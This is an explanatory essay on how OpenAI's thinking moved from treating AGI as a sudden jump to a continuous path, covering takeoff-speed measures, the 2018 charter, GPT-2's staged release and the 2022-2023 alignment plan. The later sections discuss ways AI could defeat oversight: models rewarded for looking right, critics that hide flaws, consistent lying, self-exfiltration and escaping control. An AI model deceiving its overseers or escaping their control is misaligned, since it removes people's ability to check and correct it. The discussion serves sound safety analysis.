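# OpenAI's shift from treating AGI as a discontinuity to a continuous path

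## What does it mean for AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually?

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to view the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

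OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and is much more capable than humans across most fields. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values of the people it serves. A misaligned system might carry out a user's request in a way that causes damage the user never wanted. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

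Under the charter's definition, AGI arrives on the day machines can do more than half of valuable work better than people, even if progress is gradual. That share may rise by only a percentage point a month, and nobody is likely to notice the day it passes one half. The dispute is about how big the last step is, how soon far stronger systems follow, whether the developers can still check what they have built, and how much of the progress toward AGI the public has seen.

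### Four claims behind one word

OpenAI left "discontinuous" undefined in its statement, and the word can carry at least four claims.

In one sense, AGI would arrive suddenly if a new system scored far above the earlier trend on some measure of ability. For example, translation programs might gain two points a year on an exam for a decade, and then the next program might gain forty. A jump like this implies little else. The new program may be useless outside translation, and its developers may check its output the same way they checked the last one's and release it the week they finish it.

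A different claim concerns how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition that forecasters call takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a system might do the work of one competent engineer in January, and its successors might outdo every engineering firm in the world by June. This could happen without a break in the trend if progress was already steep or steepened gradually. The best-known version is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that such an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the one before. It could still look much like one to the people living through it. The group doubts that an explosion will happen, because feedback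 loops are common and rarely run fast and far enough to dominate, but it treats the question as open. A fast takeoff would not necessarily defeat oversight or surprise the public either, since each generation of systems might reliably check the next, and the developer might release each one as soon as it was finished.

Safety methods can also stop working at some point while AI capabilities are improving smoothly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. A rater can check a summary of one page against the original. But with a long computer program that no rater can follow, the rater can only say which version looks better, so training rewards programs for looking right. This can happen even if the model has improved no more than usual that year, superintelligence is decades away, and the public has had access to every earlier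 version. OpenAI predicted this kind of failure in July 2023, when it wrote that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* quotes the passage. The response belongs to a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and each author in the series speaks only for themselves.

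Progress can also be sudden for the public when development is gradual. Suppose a developer trains a slightly better model every three months, keeps the first seven for its own staff and releases the eighth. The public gets two years of progress in a day, although the models improved steadily inside the company, the takeoff may be slow, and the safety team may have had no trouble with any of the eight.

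This last kind of jump is the only one that a developer can largely prevent, and iterative deployment is a policy for preventing it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), explained the policy by saying that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. But a developer can show the public only the steps that exist, so if capability itself jumps, the public will experience that jump even if each system is released promptly.

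Each of the four claims can be true without the others, so evidence about one settles little about the rest. Scores on a standard test can rise smoothly even if raters can no longer judge what a model writes, and releasing models gradually does not by itself lengthen a takeoff. MIRI objects that much of the debate confuses "continuous" with "slow and gradual". In forecasting, "continuous" usually means that new results follow the trend in past data, and that trend can still lead to alarming results.

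### Progress in years of the earlier trend

A claim that a system "came out of nowhere" is hard to test without specifying how far above the trend a result must be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

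The group's own worked case shows the calculation. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so it should now stand at 610. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it arrived in five:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

For a technology that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years' progress moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also judges separately, and by its own admission subjectively, whether the jump is "robust", meaning that the old trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of it.

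Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of why anyone who calls a technology discontinuous should specify the measure. They put explosives about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were progress at all in terms of cost, though it called that evidence weak.

The choice of trend line matters as much, because people who agree on every data point can still disagree about whether a jump took place. The SS Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. The lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years if one fits a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, to the same records.

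A trend can also become much steeper with little or no jump. Land-speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet-propelled cars were introduced and by 164 miles per hour a year afterward. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate when it treated the records as one linear trend, but it found four when it split them into several straight lines, the largest equal to 25 years. The ninetyfold increase in pace may matter more than either result to people trying to keep up with a technology.

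AI Impacts sets aside the jump that occurs whenever the first unit of anything appears. The number of units goes from zero to one, which on this scale is infinitely many years of progress in a single step. The first AGI will be a jump in that sense, but so is the first scooter of any new brand, which makes this kind of jump uninformative. A leap in a broader quantity that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would be informative. The group thinks an important technology is unlikely to arrive without any such quantity to compare it with.

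AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate for technology in general. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts had reviewed the arguments that AGI is special before it finished this count, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It was not persuaded that a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where it considered the rate extremely low. It noted that many thinkers disagree.

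AI Impacts associates discontinuity with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that rivals cannot contest, and with a single deployment mattering more than all others. Both arguably require a large jump in capability. If the strongest system is only slightly better than the second strongest, no single launch matters much more than the others.

### Why a "slow" takeoff is fast

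Takeoff is about duration, so it needs its own scale. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that this leaves it unclear what has to happen for takeoff to have occurred.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, proposed a test that statisticians could in principle apply. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

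The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided the economy does not shrink in the other three years. The test is therefore meaningful only if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts.

Turned into annual growth, the doublings look like this:

| World output doubles in | Steady growth per year |
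|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row is close to the pace of recent decades. A takeoff that is "slow" by Christiano's test therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, followed by even faster growth. Most such takeoffs would count as moderate in Bostrom's terms.

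Christiano expects that stretch because a slightly worse version of a powerful machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already be very valuable. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his illustration that before there is AI that can bring 100% annual growth, there will be AI that can bring perhaps 50%, and that the gap is likely to be years rather than months or decades. The essay also describes how the debate's terms changed from "fast" and "slow" to "discontinuous" and "continuous", and argues that progress could be continuous even if the gap were much shorter than years.

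*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year, which is less time than governments take to pass many ordinary laws.

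Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense also causes upheaval earlier. Weaker systems will have already remade much of the economy by the time the most powerful ones appear, so whatever institutions do about superintelligence will happen during that disruption. In a fast takeoff, life may look fairly normal until shortly before then.

World output is an imprecise measure, however. AI affects it only once firms and households use the technology, so even a very capable model barely changes it while the model stays inside a laboratory. Slow adoption could make a sharp rise in capability look gradual. A system that escaped human control before the economy had absorbed it might prevent output from doubling, and the test then could not be used to classify the case that worries people most.

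### OpenAI's documents from 2018 to 2026

The texts in which OpenAI addressed these questions differ in authority. The charter binds the company, at least on paper. *Their principles*, a critical essay on Substack, quotes the charter's best-known promise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two essays in 2026 under his own name. The Brazilian magazine Exame covered the earlier one, *An Alien Mind*, in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The later one, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), is about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed *People must remain in control of the future* jointly with the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described its proposal as a high-level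 idea whose details would matter a lot.

| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Definition of AGI; promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first |
| 2019 | Announcement of GPT-2, an early language model | Decision to hold back the full model for fear of malicious use |
| August 2022 | *Our approach to alignment research* | Plan for aligning AI through experiments and human feedback |
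| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Altman's case for an early AGI with a slow takeoff |
| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | New research team for the alignment of superintelligence |
| March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems |
| April 2026 | Altman's *Our principles* | Five operating principles, with iterative deployment among the means |
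| September 2026 | *An Alien Mind*, as covered by Exame | Pachocki's call for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns |
| 22 November 2026 | Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* | Perplexity as a shared measure of progress among developers |
| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Evolving limits on superintelligence; safeguards at successive capability thresholds |

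## Did OpenAI treat AGI as a sudden event before 2020?

Before 2020, OpenAI's founders took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive suddenly, but the main documents from the period do not show that they had settled on this view. Altman wrote in 2015 that progress might suddenly accelerate, but said in the same sentence that it might be gradual. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever came closest to the view OpenAI later described when he told colleagues in 2017 that they might one day wake up to AGI. The 2018 charter has clauses consistent with either a sudden or a gradual arrival. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it named fake news and spam as the dangers.

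### Altman's 2015 posts and the founding plan

Altman published two posts about machine intelligence on his personal blog in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was president of the start-up funder Y Combinator. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the second post on 6 March. The posts are evidence of what one founder thought, and OpenAI never adopted them.

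In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he added in parentheses that it might instead be so gradual that people would barely perceive it. He called progress in the field a "double exponential" because programs and computers were improving exponentially and self-improving software would also improve exponentially. But multiplying two exponentials only gives a steeper exponential. In a true double exponential, the growth rate itself keeps growing, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. Neither curve has a break, so the fast takeoff Altman described, an intelligence explosion driven by recursive self-improvement, needs no jump above the trend.

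In another passage, Altman comes closer to describing a sudden jump. He thought researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away" from matching human intelligence. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains look much alike but have wildly different capabilities. If a single missing idea separates weak systems from strong ones, finding it could bring a large, sudden advance. But Altman offered this as one end of a wide range, and he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away.

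In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably still decades away" and asked governments to regulate its development. He wrote that what happened with the first such system seemed very important. He wanted the law to require that the first system do no harm to humanity, watch for rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Special rules for the first system make the most sense if it will be far ahead of the second.

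His other proposals assume that AI progresses in steps people can inspect. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement beyond a certain checkpoint. He doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its public strategy depended on a fairly slow takeoff. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay critical of the new organization, quotes an interview with its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and to be free for everyone to use. He thought many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor.

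Such a balance requires AIs of roughly equal strength. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and has started building a ring around the sun. In a "hard takeoff" like this, nobody has time to build the other AIs needed to restrain it. Openness would add to the danger, because if a careful team published its design before testing it, a careless team could use the design and skip the tests. Slate Star Codex concluded that OpenAI's approach made sense only if AI improved slowly.

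The founders therefore either did not expect a hard takeoff or had not thought through what one would mean for their plan. Altman had at least considered the bad case, telling the interviewer that if a single AI vastly stronger than everything else went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

### Sutskever's emails

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent the essay to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to fellow OpenAI leaders Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, and Sutskever answered within the hour. His reply appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

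Sutskever restated the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI that takes off. He did not estimate how likely either condition was. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought sharing everything was still right at the time because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

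The email shows that the possibility of a hard takeoff was serious enough to affect a central policy, but not that OpenAI expected one, since someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance could have written the same email. When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit in a public post, it quoted the email's lines about openness in the main text but not the sentence about a hard takeoff.

Seven weeks after that email, Sutskever told Musk that researchers still had to solve several problems to reach human-level AI, including how a system could transfer what it learned from one task to another. This contradicted the idea that the field might need only one more algorithm to get there.

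By the summer of 2017 he was describing a much more abrupt change. In an email of 12 July he predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times, and that the world was not prepared for the resulting changes in capability. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within two to four further years. On his fastest schedule, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025.

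Sutskever thought the algorithm would come from experiments in which AI agents compete. In self-play, agents learn by trial and error while competing against one another, so each always faces opponents of about its own ability and must improve to keep winning. In June 2017 he called self-play a key path to AGI and wrote that it pushed agents to become more intelligent "without bound". OpenAI was then training agents to play the video game Dota 2 and to wrestle in simulation.

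A researcher following this path might see agents win games for years, then suddenly find that a much larger training run had produced general intelligence. That closely matches OpenAI's 2025 account of its old view, in which systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. But Sutskever still expected plenty of warning signs. In the July email, he predicted that within three years robotics would be solved, an AI would prove a long-standing theorem, and chatbots would be convincing.

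Altman recalled a similar picture in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). In this "original conception", highly evolved reinforcement-learning agents compete with each other and develop intelligence in a way that people cannot really observe. By 2023 he thought this less likely than it had first seemed, and he counted the change among several pieces of good luck, including the unexpected progress of language models, which learn from text that people have written.

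The footnote is Altman's recollection, written six years after Sutskever's emails and after language models had succeeded. Altman did not say how many people at OpenAI held this view or how likely they thought it was to be right. The 2017 emails confirm that at least one founder, Sutskever, placed great hope in competing agents, but he did not write in them that the process would be impossible to observe.

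Another footnote in the same essay is a reason not to rely too heavily on Altman's memory. In it, he wrote that OpenAI originally thought it should release everything and had since changed its mind. But Sutskever had told him in January 2016, three weeks after the launch, that OpenAI would become less open as it approached its goal.

### The 2018 charter

In its charter, OpenAI did not predict a discontinuity and wrote only that the timeline to AGI remained uncertain. Still, some of the charter's promises would make little sense without a decisive final period, and others without important developments before it.

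The clause on long-term safety depends most on AGI development having a decisive end. OpenAI was concerned that "late-stage AGI development" might become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. A late stage implies an end that people can recognize as it approaches. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start assisting it, which requires a leader and an endpoint. If five companies each improved their systems a little every month, it would be hard to tell which was about to build AGI or why the other four should stop.

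OpenAI's Charter promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If one missing idea could turn a weak system into AGI, outsiders could rarely estimate those odds in time, and the promise would almost never take effect. OpenAI must therefore have thought it at least possible to see AGI coming two years ahead, rather than expecting it to arrive overnight. However, it left itself room by calling the trigger typical and leaving the details to case-by-case agreements.

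The clause on broadly distributed benefits can be read as treating AGI as either a sudden event or a gradual development. OpenAI promised to use any influence it obtained over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which may suggest one momentous launch. But it also promised to avoid enabling uses of "AI or AGI" that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, so it also had earlier, weaker systems in mind.

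In the charter's clause on technical leadership, OpenAI said it believed AI would have broad societal impact before AGI, and it promised to try to lead in the areas closest to its mission. This belief is the clearest sign of gradualism in the charter. It is hard to reconcile with the 2025 account of the old view, because AI that solves only toy problems would not have a broad impact.

In its charter, OpenAI also promised to provide public goods that help society "navigate the path to AGI", which at the time included most of its research. It expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. Sutskever had argued for the same shift in 2016 with a hard takeoff in mind, but anyone who expected AI to become a little more dangerous each year would want it too. OpenAI did not promise iterative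 deployment in the charter, but Altman included it in his 2026 principles.

### The release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it cited its earlier expectation that it would publish less. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. It seemed to produce a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

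OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version, code for generating text with it and a technical paper. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was the risk that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI did not mention AGI or a model escaping human control.

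OpenAI called its decision about publishing GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped GPT-2 would become a case study for a field that would eventually have to decide what to publish. Practising on a weak model is sensible both for people who expect the danger to grow slowly and for people who expect a sudden jump, who may get no other chance to practise. OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as part of its earlier view of AGI as a sudden event, but others dispute this.

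Many researchers were hostile to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work, in a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted. She added that other groups were already working on similar models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) listed academics' complaints, starting with the claim that the model was nothing special. These critics thought OpenAI was encouraging the public to see an ordinary step as a leap.

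The handling of the press made this worse. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers he knew of had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected to the early access and cited a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. Soumith Chintala, the creator of the programming library PyTorch, thought OpenAI had blurred the message that language models were becoming powerful enough to need a discussion with the message that OpenAI had built a model that could take over the world. KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) reproduces his comment.

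Others approved of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described reactions among AI policy specialists as largely positive, even though GPT-2 was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers must consider possible misuse before releasing a model. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage explained at a panel covered by VentureBeat that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm.

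In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between releases to watch for harm. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Synced (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November, a little under nine months after the February announcement.

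| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Code for generating text; technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release; a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report; a stronger detector |

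OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts, 117 million and 345 million, for the first two models. From May it also shared the larger versions with selected partners.

### What the staged release found

OpenAI and its partners used the months between GPT-2 releases to study misuse, persuasiveness and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. The researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, where some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam or phishing. These people showed little technical understanding, and the researchers saw none of them write code for it. The discussions had declined by mid-May.

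The team acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also took place before OpenAI published the full model, so the results provided little evidence of what people would do with it.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested how extremists could use GPT-2 by fine-tuning copies of it on texts from four ideologies. The models produced propaganda that was largely consistent with each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of this text, although it almost never mistook human writing for machine-generated text.

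Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how persuasive GPT-2's writing was. In their first study, a person picked the most readable of GPT-2's attempts to continue a *New York Times* article. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found picks from the two larger models credible around 75% of the time, about the same as real *Times* articles.

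A second study used software instead of a human editor to clean up the stories, which made it a better test of mass-produced disinformation. It used 300 stories from each of three models, all generated from the first sentence of one article about a North Korean ship. Two hundred people per model each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The first increase in size added 0.65 points, but the second added only 0.19, which was not a statistically significant gain. Many readers could not follow the logic of the stories, and some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written them.

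One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the full GPT-2 model was that its output was only slightly more convincing than that of the 774-million-parameter version. This was an argument from continuity, because the smaller version had been public since August without visible harm.

Detection became harder as the models grew. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest when the text was generated in one common way. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had a stronger detector that identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

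Even 95% accuracy is too low for a platform that has to check everything its users post. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. It will correctly flag 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six will be right. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

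A detector trained on text from a large model also worked well on text from smaller models, but one trained on text from a small model did worse on text from larger models. This is a problem for any plan to learn from small models before releasing bigger ones, because the public first gets the text that is less useful for training detectors. OpenAI reduced the problem in May by publishing sample outputs from all four model sizes.

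Withholding the model was delaying others less and less. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results. Other developers released larger language models that autumn while OpenAI was still withholding its own. OpenAI nevertheless kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the developers of future powerful models a test case of a complete staged release.

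## What did the alignment plans of 2022 and 2023 assume about jumps in capability?

OpenAI's 2022 plan for aligning AGI depended on fairly continuous progress, which OpenAI listed among the plan's limitations. The company hoped to learn how to align strong systems by practising on weaker ones, and it warned that most of those lessons might not carry over after a major jump in capability. In 2023 OpenAI chose a harder target, aligning superintelligence, because it was unsure how fast AI would improve. It expected its existing methods to fail before AI reached that level, even if capability rose smoothly.

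### From human feedback to automated research

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu presented OpenAI's plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (24 August 2022). They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. They wanted to build something more limited, an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and then help with the remaining problems. They thought they could probably build it without fundamentally new ideas.

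The plan starts with RLHF. People compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI had used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger that had only learned to predict text. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3's original training.

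OpenAI also learned from selling access to InstructGPT that some customers found it much less creative than the original models. OpenAI had not noticed this when it ran public benchmarks. InstructGPT still failed some simple instructions, made false statements and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI, because much of an AGI's work would be too hard for people to judge.

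People would check harder work with help from other AI models. For example, OpenAI had trained a model to summarize books. Few raters have time to read a whole book, so the model also wrote chapter summaries that they could check the book summary against. In another experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. Criticisms helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

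This part of the plan assumes that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike explained the idea in a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Programmers often miss bugs in code, but they can usually confirm a bug once someone points it out. A person working with an AI critic can therefore supervise a model on harder tasks than a person working alone. That model can become the basis of a better critic, which helps people supervise still harder tasks. OpenAI's main version of this idea was recursive reward modeling.

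Filan suggested that if people reward critiques that sound good, they may get a critic that makes them better at finding what merely seems wrong, and each round of training could reinforce the mistake. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and thought researchers could measure it by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer, training one copy of a model to tell the two versions apart, and asking another copy to write a critique. If the first copy detects the flaw far more often than the critiques mention it, the critiques are leaving out information that the model has.

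In the last step, AI systems would take over more and more of the alignment research while people reviewed the results. OpenAI thought a fairly narrow system would be enough if it was about as good as people at the relevant tasks. Language models seemed well suited to the work because they had already learned a lot about human values from the internet and, without further training, did not pursue goals of their own. Much of the research consists of writing text and code, so a model could do it without unrestricted internet access.

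Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The last few percent matter so much because people become the bottleneck. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time, the most that total output can grow is:

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Researchers can get at most ten times as much done when 90% of their work is automated, 100 times as much at 99%, and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%.

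### What a jump would break

"Our approach to alignment research", which OpenAI published in August 2022, lists as a limitation that aligning AGI would probably involve very different problems from aligning existing models. OpenAI expected the transition to be "somewhat continuous", but if there were "major discontinuities or paradigm shifts", most lessons from aligning models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

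Human feedback would be the first part of the plan to fail after a jump in capability. It would eventually fail under smooth progress too, but gradually. Raters would miss a few more errors with each new model, so OpenAI would have time to notice and give them better AI critics. After a large jump, raters who could judge most of one model's work might be able to judge very little of the next model's.

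AI critics might hold up better, because OpenAI could build a critic from the new model itself, making it about as capable as the model it checks, however large the jump. But people would still need to know whether to trust the critic. When progress is gradual, they can test a new critic with the help of an older one they have already tested. After a jump, the older critic may be too weak to help, leaving people to rely on a critic they cannot check.

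Automated alignment research needs a model that is capable enough to help but not yet able to deceive or escape from its developers. Gradual progress gives developers a better chance of having such a model for a while. After a jump, the first model capable enough to help could already be too dangerous to use.

Even if capabilities grew without a jump, developers might never get a model that was both safe and useful for alignment research. "Our approach to alignment research" says that the least capable models able to help with this research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Leike told Filan that it was very hard to know the order in which a model would gain skills as it grew. He proposed measuring the dangerous skills directly, especially lying consistently and self-exfiltration, in which a model gets past security and copies itself to another computer. Developers could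 then compare those skills with how much the model helps their research.

Some of the plan's methods would still work after a jump in capability. Researchers could plant flaws in a new model's work and count how many the evaluators catch. But they would have to repeat the tests, because a good result for the old model would be weak evidence about a much more capable one.

A paradigm shift is a change in how developers build AI, and it can happen without a jump in capability. One example is Sutskever's 2017 idea of reaching AGI through agents that compete with each other. The training of such agents might include little information about human values, so lessons from a model trained on much of the internet might not apply to them, even if they were no more capable. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may be a later example.

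Critics thought the reliance on continuity was a serious weakness. They argued that after a jump OpenAI could no longer improve its methods by trial and error, and that AI capable of useful alignment research might not appear until AI could already overpower people. They also asked how OpenAI would find out whether a jump was likely, and how it would change its plan if the evidence suggested it was. These criticisms apply most strongly if a single training run takes developers past every model that is both useful and controllable. A smaller jump would still invalidate some earlier lessons, but developers might have a model they could safely use for research.

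Another objection applies however smoothly AI improves. A commenter in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting the alignment proposals that look best to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. The commenter thought this made checking the research no easier than doing it. A reply said it was very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research.

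This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, starts with evaluation failures involving AIs that are not actively working against people. It distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation combines the two. For example, people often trust a paper partly because they trust the laboratory behind it. They would have no track record for a new kind of AI researcher, and a jump in capability would make the old model's record less relevant.

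### Leike's case for optimism

Leike defended the plan on 5 December 2022 in a post on his own site, which Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, described as arguments in favor and "responses to common objections". Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces his five reasons for thinking it could work:

- Recent developments in AI had made alignment look easier.
- OpenAI only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than its own researchers could.
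- Checking alignment research is easier than producing it.
- OpenAI could measure its progress and keep improving its methods.
- Language models would become good enough to do useful alignment research.

Leike's first reason was that the field had already moved from training agents in games to training language models, which he thought made it much easier to tell a system what people want. His argument does not rule out another paradigm shift, which could just as easily make alignment harder.

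The more modest goal reduces the damage a jump could do, because methods designed by people would only have to work until OpenAI had a system that could do alignment research better than its staff, rather than until superintelligence. But a jump could still happen before then. The fourth reason depends most on continuity, since measuring and improving a method takes several rounds, and the results of one round have to be relevant to the next.

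Leike also set a standard that does not depend on continuity. He put the burden of proof on developers, who must demonstrate that each new system is aligned well enough and cannot instead ask critics to prove that something has changed since earlier systems. Under this rule, a developer cannot release a new model merely because the last one caused no harm. The rule does not specify what evidence would be enough, which is hardest to settle when the new model is much more capable than any tested before.

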